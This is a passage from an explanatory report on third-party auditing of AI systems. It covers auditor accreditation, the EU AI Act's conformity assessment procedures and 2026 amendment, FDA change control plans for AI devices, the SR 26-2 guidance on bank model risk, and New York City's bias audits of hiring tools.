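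Other parts transfer badly. Inspecting computer hardware for signs of secret training makes little sense for the X-ray company, and an AAL-2 audit would cost at least a third of its annual sales if those were $3 million. The levels also focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and model theft, so an audit of hiring software needs its own criteria on discrimination.

### Accreditation and the shortage of auditors

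Accreditation is an authorized body's formal recognition that an auditor is competent to do a certain kind of work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, which makes it hard for a hospital to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

Few people have all the skills an audit requires. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine an organisation's controls and evidence. Auditing the X-ray tool also requires a radiologist. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a basic qualification with endorsements for specialities, and a lead auditor who is responsible for the team's work.

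An accredited auditor can still do a poor audit, so auditors need oversight too. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, oversees the auditors of listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar nonprofit body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Many of its board members should come from outside both AI and auditing, to reduce the risk that industry captures it.

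Such a body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two often disagree, their verdicts are not reliable, but agreement can be misleading too. Suppose two auditors each pass 90 of the same 100 systems. By chance alone they would give the same verdict on about 82% of them, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A common correction, known as Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

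If the auditors agree on 92 systems, κ is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56, which is much lower than the raw agreement rate of 92%. Auditors who overlook the same fault will also agree, so the body would need to examine the quality of their evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on third-party safety assessment of frontier AI. It suggests training academics, who already have many of the technical skills. Auditors may also avoid the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, since their fees are small compared with the damages they could face. Partnership on AI says demand for independent assurance is lower than its value would justify. Without more paying clients, firms have little reason to train more auditors.

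The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market. They added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, which the department thought could grow to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. But third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market, so the figures greatly overstate the supply of independent auditors. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so its plans may not be current policy.

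The shortage of assessors could weaken the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, because companies that sign it agree to independent external evaluations only as far as they can find qualified assessors. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to require of evaluators of the models with the most serious risks, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The think tank interface has asked the office for a clear accreditation scheme, and has asked both the office and member states for grants and other funding to increase the number of assessors.

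American proposals vary more widely and include audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, and government approval before release. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), surveys them, and a companion analysis, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), sets out eight factors that effective assessment requires. CDT warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Giving auditors more independence and better access could not have fixed this alone, because the law limited what they had to examine.

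## The European Union's conformity assessment for high-risk AI

Before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, the system must undergo a conformity assessment to demonstrate that it meets the AI Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Outside assessors take part mainly when the AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or when it analyses biometric data, such as faces.

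### Two ways to become high-risk

The X-ray tool and the hiring software from the earlier sections are both high-risk, but for different reasons.

The X-ray tool is high-risk under Article 6(1), the rule for regulated products and their safety components, because medical device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The Act's Annex I lists the relevant product laws.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment of July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the term no longer covers AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance. Software that sends lifts to the busiest floors would normally be excluded. But the term still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the same software would count if a fault could move a lift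 while its doors were open.

The hiring software is high-risk because Annex III lists its use. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and justice. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

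The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must record its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see those reasons. When a provider has claimed the exemption, an auditor should read the reasons closely, because a provider that claims it wrongly avoids all the other duties for high-risk systems.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

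Article 43 of the AI Act assigns each high-risk system a conformity assessment procedure. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, show that the procedure depends mainly on why the system is high-risk. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. The procedures below include the 2026 amendment.

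| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and exams | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | Notified body |
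| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | The procedure in the product's own law, with additions from the AI Act | Usually a notified body |
| AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and other products in Section B of Annex I | Whatever the product's own law prescribes | Depends on that law |

Systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III need no outside assessor. If a system falls under both Annex III and a product law listed in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the product law's procedure. Special rules apply to biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

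### What internal control involves

Under Annex VI, the hiring-software company confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It also uses its technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product complies with EU law.

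This is a first-party audit, so the CE marking on hiring software does not mean that anyone outside the company that made it has examined it. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking.

Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include the system's purpose and design, its data, testing and validation procedures, measures of accuracy, dated and signed test reports, and the plan for monitoring after sale. An auditor would want these records anyway. The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, supply this information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

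A company that builds its product on someone else's model may not have all this information. The Act requires it to agree in writing with its supplier on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Before signing the contract, the hiring-software company should therefore settle whether it will be told about updates to the language model and can test them first.

### Annex VII step by step

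Suppose a company sells software that picks out banned supporters in a stadium crowd by their faces, in a country that allows this. It has not fully applied harmonised standards, so it needs a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure:

1. The company applies for a review of its quality management system. It submits documentation of that system, a list of the AI products the system covers and the technical documentation for each.
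2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17, and gives its reasons. This is evaluation of the organisation, not a test of the software.
3. The company makes a separate application for the software itself. The notified body examines the technical documentation, and part of this work is verification, such as comparing the declared accuracy with the test reports.
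4. Where relevant and necessary, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
5. The notified body can ask for more evidence or require the company to run more tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body has to carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
6. As a last resort, the notified body can get access to the model, including its parameters.
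7. The notified body issues a certificate or refuses one, with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the refusal, the company has to retrain the software before it applies again.
8. The company tells the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.
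9. The notified body carries out periodic audits of the quality management system, with access to the premises where the company designs and tests its software. It can also test certified software again.

Most of the testing takes place in step 5, where the notified body has considerable power. If the company tested only in daylight, the notified body can demand results from evening matches. Suppose the software wrongly flags one supporter in 10,000 in daylight and one in 1,000 under floodlights. In a crowd of 30,000, it would produce 3 false matches in daylight and 30 under floodlights. A notified body that read only the daylight report would have no reason to refuse the certificate.

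The "validation" data in step 4 are used to compare versions of a model, so access to them doesn't show that anyone has validated the software in a stadium. The Act requires accuracy to be appropriate to the intended purpose, which is partly a question of validation, but Annex VII doesn't require the notified body to visit a stadium and see how stewards treat the 30 people whom the software wrongly flags.

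#### Access to the model

For step 6, the notified body must show that access to the model is necessary and make a reasoned request. It must also have exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and found them insufficient. Access is still subject to the law on trade secrets and intellectual property.

This rule protects providers, but it leaves some of the most efficient tests until last, such as using the model's internals to find small changes to an image that alter the result. A provider could also argue that the notified body still has other means to try. The rule would work better if the notified body could request access as soon as it had a specific question that it was unlikely to answer with other evidence.

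The company must declare in both applications that it has not made the same application to another notified body. This prevents it from running two assessments at once and using the more favourable one. It may not stop the company from informally consulting several notified bodies before it applies.

#### Changes and later audits

A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, after which the notified body has to reassess the system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment sooner, whether the provider used internal control or the Annex VII procedure. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. An auditor should therefore compare the system's actual changes with that plan.

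The notified body depends on the company to report changes, and the company may not know about all of them. For example, a stadium could lower the score at which the software reports a match. Annex VII covers changes of which the provider "becomes aware", so it would cover this one only if the stadium told the company or the company's monitoring revealed it.

### Where validation enters

Providers may test a high-risk system in real conditions before sale, on their own or with the organisations that will use it. This permission originally covered the uses in Annex III. The 2026 amendment extended it to products in Section A of Annex I and allowed member states to set up similar schemes for products in Section B. These tests could provide good evidence of validation, but the AI Act does not require them.

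Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a *post-market monitoring system* after sale. The provider collects data, partly from deployers, on how the AI system performs in use, and analyses it to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin.

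For hiring software, the company might collect selection rates from employers every month and compare them between groups. If employers share the data, this would show whether differences are growing, but the company would still have to act on the results. Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the monitoring arrangements as part of the quality management system and checks in later audits that the company follows them. Under internal control, an outsider may see the arrangements only if an authority asks for them.

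### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write it, and their experts draft it while Commission officials observe. The Commission then checks that the standard reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

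The Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The work is far behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

The European standards bodies have completed one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, they adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the decision citing it. The rest were still in development in October, including prEN 18229-1, on logging (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026), and prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. The prefix "pr" marks a draft,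 so following either document does not create a presumption of conformity.

The new standard EN 18286 should help providers organise their work under Article 17, including design, documentation and control over a system's life. BSI, which sells the standard, lists testing, validation, monitoring and change management among the activities that Article 17 covers. But the standard does not settle what level of accuracy is "appropriate" under Article 15. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, published by the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, therefore exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything".

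The missing standards also affect who has to assess a system. The provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include data, human oversight and accuracy. EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is not one of those requirements, so the stadium company would need a notified body if the duties applied today. Once standards for the other requirements are in place, the company could apply them and assess itself, so more standards could lead to fewer outside assessments.

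In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An auditor who relies on the presumption of conformity needs to know what a standard covers, and it would also help to know what its drafters rejected.

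### What the 2026 amendment changed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, mainly because the standards and the national arrangements for assessment were late.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. The duties apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. A company that releases hiring software in November 2027 could therefore sell that version for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An employer that buys an older product could ask for the same documentation by contract.

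The most important change to the assessments themselves concerns regulated products. The original Act added its technical requirements to each product law's procedure, along with Annex VII's rules on data access, further tests, model access and retraining. The amended Article 43(3) keeps those rules and adds the later audits and the review of the quality management system. The X-ray company can combine this review with the one that medical device law already requires.

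Some product laws in Section A let a manufacturer assess its own product, without a notified body, if it follows harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer has this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. EN 18286 does not cover all of them.

The amendment could also reduce the AI Act's role in some sectors. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the corresponding AI Act duties can be limited. The change is larger for machinery, because the amendment moved it from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its duties on quality management and monitoring,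 but it won't be clear how closely they match until the Commission adopts them.

#### Whether there will be enough notified bodies

A notified body needs a designation that covers the type of AI system it assesses under the Act. A new annex lists the types and separates, for example, image-processing software from generative AI. The list should help a hospital or provider check that an assessor has relevant skills, though a designation for image processing does not show that the assessor has a radiologist on staff.

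In May 2026 Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation might not begin until early 2027 because the EU and member states first had to adopt further rules. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the products before August 2028. Team-NB's members want an easier path to designation, so they have a reason to emphasize delays, but the steps Team-NB describes do take time.

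The final law, adopted two months later, partly addresses the concern. It lets existing notified bodies for products apply once under both laws, but only where the product law provides for this. Existing bodies can also assess high-risk AI for a limited time if authorities have already checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months, which would end it about six months before the duties for products begin. The X-ray company should therefore ask its notified body early whether it plans to seek designation for AI.

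The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any compulsory third-party assessment of a system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except for products under Annex I. It is also responsible when a system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission has to delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and can withdraw the task from one that does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the notified body answers to the Commission as well as to the provider.

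### Whether product procedures suit AI

Jacobs and colleagues recorded which assessment procedures every product law in Section A lets manufacturers use for each category of product. Most of these laws draw on a common set of procedures called *modules*, labelled A to H. In Module B, a notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen of the product. In Module H, it assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system. Annex VII closely resembles a variant of Module H that also includes a design examination, but the researchers found that few product laws offer this variant.

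Jacobs and colleagues' main criticism is that many of the other modules suit physical products better than AI. For example, a gas boiler might use AI to shut off the burner when it detects danger. Under one of the available combinations of modules, a notified body examines the design and then checks finished boilers against it. These checks could reveal a faulty valve, but not how the company would respond if a software update made the AI worse at detecting danger. They consider examining the product inconclusive for systems that are hard to interpret or continue to learn, unless somebody also assesses the organisation and continues to check it.

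All four researchers work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body. It accredits organisations that assess conformity, so it could gain from a greater role for outside assessors. The article states that its views are not necessarily those of DAkkS. The mapping is easy to trust because anyone can check it against the published laws. The judgement that AI needs more outside assessment is more open to influence, and it rests on legal and technical argument rather than data on how products performed after different types of assessment.

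The article appeared in July 2026, but the journal had accepted it in March, before the final amendment. Several of its criticisms now need revision:

| Criticism by Jacobs and colleagues | Position under the amended law |
|---|---|
| Some product procedures include no review of the quality system and no later audits | Largely resolved, because Article 43(3) now adds both |
| The Commission's proposed amendment would have removed the rules on data access and further tests | Resolved, because the final text keeps them |
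| An AI component makes a product high-risk only if the product's law already requires outside assessment | Still valid |
| Most custom-made medical devices escape the high-risk rules | Still valid |
| Internal control includes no later audits by an outsider | Still valid for seven of the eight areas in Annex III |

The third criticism matters because adding AI can make a product riskier. If a product law lets manufacturers assess a simple device themselves, they may still be allowed to do so after adding AI that controls a safety function, even though the device can now fail in new ways. Some product laws address this. The rules for machinery, for instance, require outside assessment of certain safety functions that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. Jacobs and colleagues found no comparable provision in most of the other laws.

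The gap for custom-made medical devices is narrower but harder to defend. Medical device law puts diagnostic software in its highest risk class if an error could kill the patient, but it generally exempts custom-made devices from outside assessment unless they are implants in that class. Article 6(1) applies only to products that require outside assessment, so diagnostic software made for one particular patient is also exempt from the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this exemption, which the amendment leaves in place.

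The new Article 43(3) also leaves it unclear whether notified bodies can run more tests during later audits of products. It applies Annex VII's rules on those audits to products, but the power to run more tests covers only systems with a particular AI Act certificate, and the product route does not adopt the paragraph under which notified bodies issue that certificate. It is also unclear how a manufacturer that lawfully assesses itself should apply rules written for a notified body. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act and the product laws interact, and could settle both questions there.

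Jacobs and colleagues are more positive about the competence of assessors. European accreditation bodies recommend that organisations carrying out Annex VII assessments meet ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for certifying products, because the work includes technical documentation as well as management. For most product procedures that apply to AI, the accreditation bodies recommend either the same standard or one for auditing management systems, with additional requirements on product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these requirements are generally suitable. That is plausible, but they are assessing a system in which their own employer plays a central part.

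### The case for self-assessment

EU product policy tells legislators to choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its risks. Outside assessment costs money and takes time, and its value depends on whether the assessor can find problems that the provider would miss or hide. According to the AI Act's preamble, one reason to limit outside assessment at first is that existing certifiers know about product safety, while listed uses such as hiring pose different risks. A body experienced in assessing lifts, for example, may be of little help in testing hiring software for discrimination.

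Waiting for an assessor can also harm people. Suppose the hiring-software company discovers that its model disadvantages women and corrects it within a week. If a notified body takes eight weeks to approve the change, employers may keep using the biased version during that time. Under internal control, the company can assess the correction itself and release it immediately. The company also knows the system best, and it remains responsible for compliance even when an outsider checks its work.

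These arguments are strongest while qualified assessors are scarce. But self-assessment still involves a conflict of interest, and a greater one than when a company pays an outside auditor, because the same company chooses the accuracy threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and signs the declaration. Rejected job applicants will rarely notice an error, so self-assessment in hiring depends heavily on authorities inspecting companies' files and repeating some of their tests.

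The Act allows the Commission to extend the Annex VII procedure, or parts of it, to any of the other listed uses after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission could begin with a random sample of hiring products, using what authorities find in companies' files to decide whether outside assessment would catch enough faults to justify the delay. In the meantime, an employer can commission its own audit or make one a condition of purchase.

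## Audit duties in medicine, banking and hiring

The EU's AI Act covers medical devices, credit models and hiring software in a single law. The United States has no equivalent, so the checks depend on the field. The Food and Drug Administration reviews most AI medical devices before their makers can sell them. Banks check their own models, and supervisors may examine how well they do it. New York City requires employers that use hiring software to have an outside auditor check it.

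### Medical devices

To sell its tool in the United States, the X-ray company must meet the FDA's quality rules for medical devices. Since 2 February 2026, these rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for device makers. The standard separates *design verification* from *design validation*. To verify the design, the company compares it with the requirements it set at the start of the project. To validate the design, the company must use representative units of the product to show, before release, that the product can meet the needs of its intended use.

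The FDA's previous rules made the same distinction. Another change, which may matter more to auditors, is that the new rules dropped an exception under which FDA investigators did not routinely see a company's internal audit reports. The reports could help investigators decide where to look, but staff who expect the FDA to read an audit may write it more cautiously.

The FDA also has a binding regulation for software that flags urgent scans. A company must specify its test protocol in advance and show that the tool triages effectively, for example by getting doctors to look at flagged images sooner. The test data must include enough cases from important groups of patients and types of scanner to estimate the tool's performance on each, with a confidence interval. The company therefore could not hide a 64% detection rate on portable scanners by pooling those images with the rest.

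The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, gives the fullest account of the evidence the agency wants for AI devices in general. It covers the source and labelling of the data, performance on data kept apart from development, results for subgroups, usability, and monitoring after sale, and it includes a sample *model card*, a short summary of what a model does and how well it performs. It uses "validation" only for evidence that a device fulfils its intended use, not in the machine-learning sense. The draft is not binding, and the FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance to publish if resources allow.

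The company produces this evidence and FDA staff review it. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require a study in patients, which is why the recall studies described earlier could compare devices with and without clinical validation. Some clinical software needs no review because Congress excluded certain decision-support tools whose reasoning a doctor can check independently. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray tool needs the FDA's permission.

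### Updating a device within approved limits

The X-ray company may want to retrain its model every few months, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission. The company can avoid this with a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes certain future changes in the original submission so that the FDA can approve them in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the company can then release covered updates without a new marketing application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

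A plan has three parts, which for the X-ray tool might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model on images from new portable scanners |
| Modification protocol | Test each version on 1,050 new cases from each type of scanner, and release it only if the lower end of the interval for the detection rate reaches 85% |
| Impact assessment | Retraining could make the tool worse on images from older scanners, so repeat those tests too |

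If version 2.1 meets the criteria, the company can release it and keep the records. If it fails, the company can't release it under the plan. A version that also looked for pneumonia would have a new intended use, so it would need a new submission even if it passed every test.

A company that retrains often can pass by luck. If it tests ten versions, each with a true detection rate of exactly 85% and each on fresh cases, every version has about a 2.5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. Reusing the same cases doesn't solve the problem, because the developers may gradually tune the model to them. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the criterion stricter after each failure, and specify where new cases will come from.

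The plan also shifts work from the FDA to the company. The FDA reviews the method once, and the company then applies it and judges the results. Each update therefore gets a first-party check that an FDA investigator may or may not examine later. This is reasonable for small, frequent changes if the plan is specific. Plans also need maintenance, and RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the December 2024 version of the guidance added a section on version control and upkeep of plans for devices already on sale. A hospital's auditor should ask for the plan and the test record of every update, because the figures in the FDA's public summary may describe a version that the hospital no longer uses.

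### Model validation in banks

A bank may lend money because a model estimates that the borrower has only a 2% chance of default. If such estimates are too low, the bank loses money. US supervisors address this danger through guidance on *model risk*. From 2011, the main text was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also issued. It recommended independent validation and a review of each model at least once a year.

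On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2. They also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance keeps the 2011 version's three parts of validation: a review of the model's *conceptual soundness*, *ongoing monitoring*, and *outcomes analysis*, which compares predictions with what happened.

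As an example of outcomes analysis, suppose a model gives 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 2%, so the bank expects about 200 defaults, but 260 occur. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be about 14, and an excess of 60 would be very unlikely by chance. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the validator has to find out whether the model is wrong or the year was unusually bad.

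Banks generally validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, but is then expected to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to consider controls, such as limits on its use.

The new guidance keeps SR 11-7's idea of *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. If the head of lending can ignore the validator who noticed the 60 extra defaults, the bank does not have effective challenge. Lam and colleagues class evaluations under SR 11-7 as internal audits because these evaluations lack robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. Banks often also have a separate internal audit team, which generally judges whether the validation process is rigorous, without repeating the validation.

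When a bank buys a model, the vendor may withhold the code and data. The bank is still expected to understand the model's design and performance, and to compare its output with real outcomes.

#### What the 2026 guidance relaxed

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it lets them vary their effort with a model's *materiality*, which depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. A model that prices a large mortgage portfolio warrants thorough validation, but the bank may only have to list and monitor one that predicts how much cash a branch needs. The guidance no longer recommends annual reviews. It also states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. This is true but incomplete, and it gives validators a weaker argument for a reporting line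 separate from the developers'.

The guidance also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Rules from 2021 already prevented supervisors from treating guidance as binding, so this is less of a change than it may seem. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

The guidance covers AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to estimate default risk and a language model to extract applicants' incomes from their bank statements. The guidance applies only to the first model, although a misread income could change the risk estimate. The agencies leave controls on the language model to the bank's governance. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes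 that the agencies plan to request information on generative and agentic AI. In the meantime, the bank should validate the two models together, and could start by comparing a sample of the extracted incomes with the original statements.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so it mainly protects banks. A credit model could predict defaults accurately and still discriminate unlawfully. Other laws address such discrimination, and a validator who followed only this guidance might not test for it.

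### New York City's bias audits

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, in effect since July 2023, makes employers responsible for the audit, even though most get their hiring software from a vendor. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

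The main calculation is simple. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 500 women and 150 of 500 men for an interview, which is 20% and 30%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

This ratio is below the four-fifths benchmark of 0.80. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

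The law sets no minimum ratio. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the city's guidance does not require employers to act on the result. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help a rejected candidate who sues for discrimination.

#### What the impact ratio omits

The ratio does not show whether the tool chooses people who can do the job. A lottery that picks 30% of women and 30% of men has a perfect ratio of 1.0 but is useless as a hiring test. A ratio of 0.67 might come from a requirement the job needs, such as a professional licence, or from an irrelevant one, such as years without a career break.

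To tell these apart, an auditor needs evidence of *validity*, such as a comparison of candidates' scores with their later job performance. Validity also matters in discrimination law, where an employer whose tool disadvantages a group may have to show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. Local Law 144 does not require evidence of validity.

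The ratio also doesn't account for chance. If 100 women and 100 men had applied, a gap as large as the one between 20% and 30% would arise about 10% of the time even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, such a gap would almost never arise by chance.

The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can also hide a problem. Suppose our employer's 1,000 applicants are combined with 9,000 from other companies, half of them women, and the tool selects 30% of each sex at those companies. The pooled selection rates are 29% for women and 30% for men, so our employer could publish a ratio of 0.97 even though its own is 0.67.

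Missing data creates even more uncertainty, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, demonstrate. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

s / (a + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the tool selects 150 of 500 women and 150 of 500 men, so the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1.0, but another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 150 / 700, or 21%, and the ratio would be 0.71. If all 200 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.67.

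These assumptions are extreme, but some applicants' sex or race was missing in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined. The range extended below 0.80 for 70% of the ratios for which they could calculate it. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

The required audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not reveal a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants.

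### How many employers complied

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the law's effects on employers' websites, as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the sites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the sample at random from a list of 511 employers, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They confirmed the students' findings and invited the employers to correct any errors.

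| | Employers | Audit report | Notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others could reasonably argue that the law did not apply to them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell how many employers are failing to comply.

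Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One other had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers that avoided the tools altogether, so the law may have changed behaviour in ways that a count of published audits would not show.

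The reports that Wright and colleagues found were favourable, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.80, probably because employers chose what to publish. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law gives employers a reason to withhold audits, because the researchers calculated that fines for not publishing could reach $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost far more.

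Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This result and the earlier one are closer than they look, because the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, and if a random 2% to 3% of ratios are low, about half of such reports will contain at least one.

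The audits were often poor. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real candidates. In some of these, the candidates' scores were randomly generated, and such scores tend to be similar for every group, however biased the tool is. The audits were also hard to follow over time. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for civil rights, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

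### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and checked the department's work on 32 companies.

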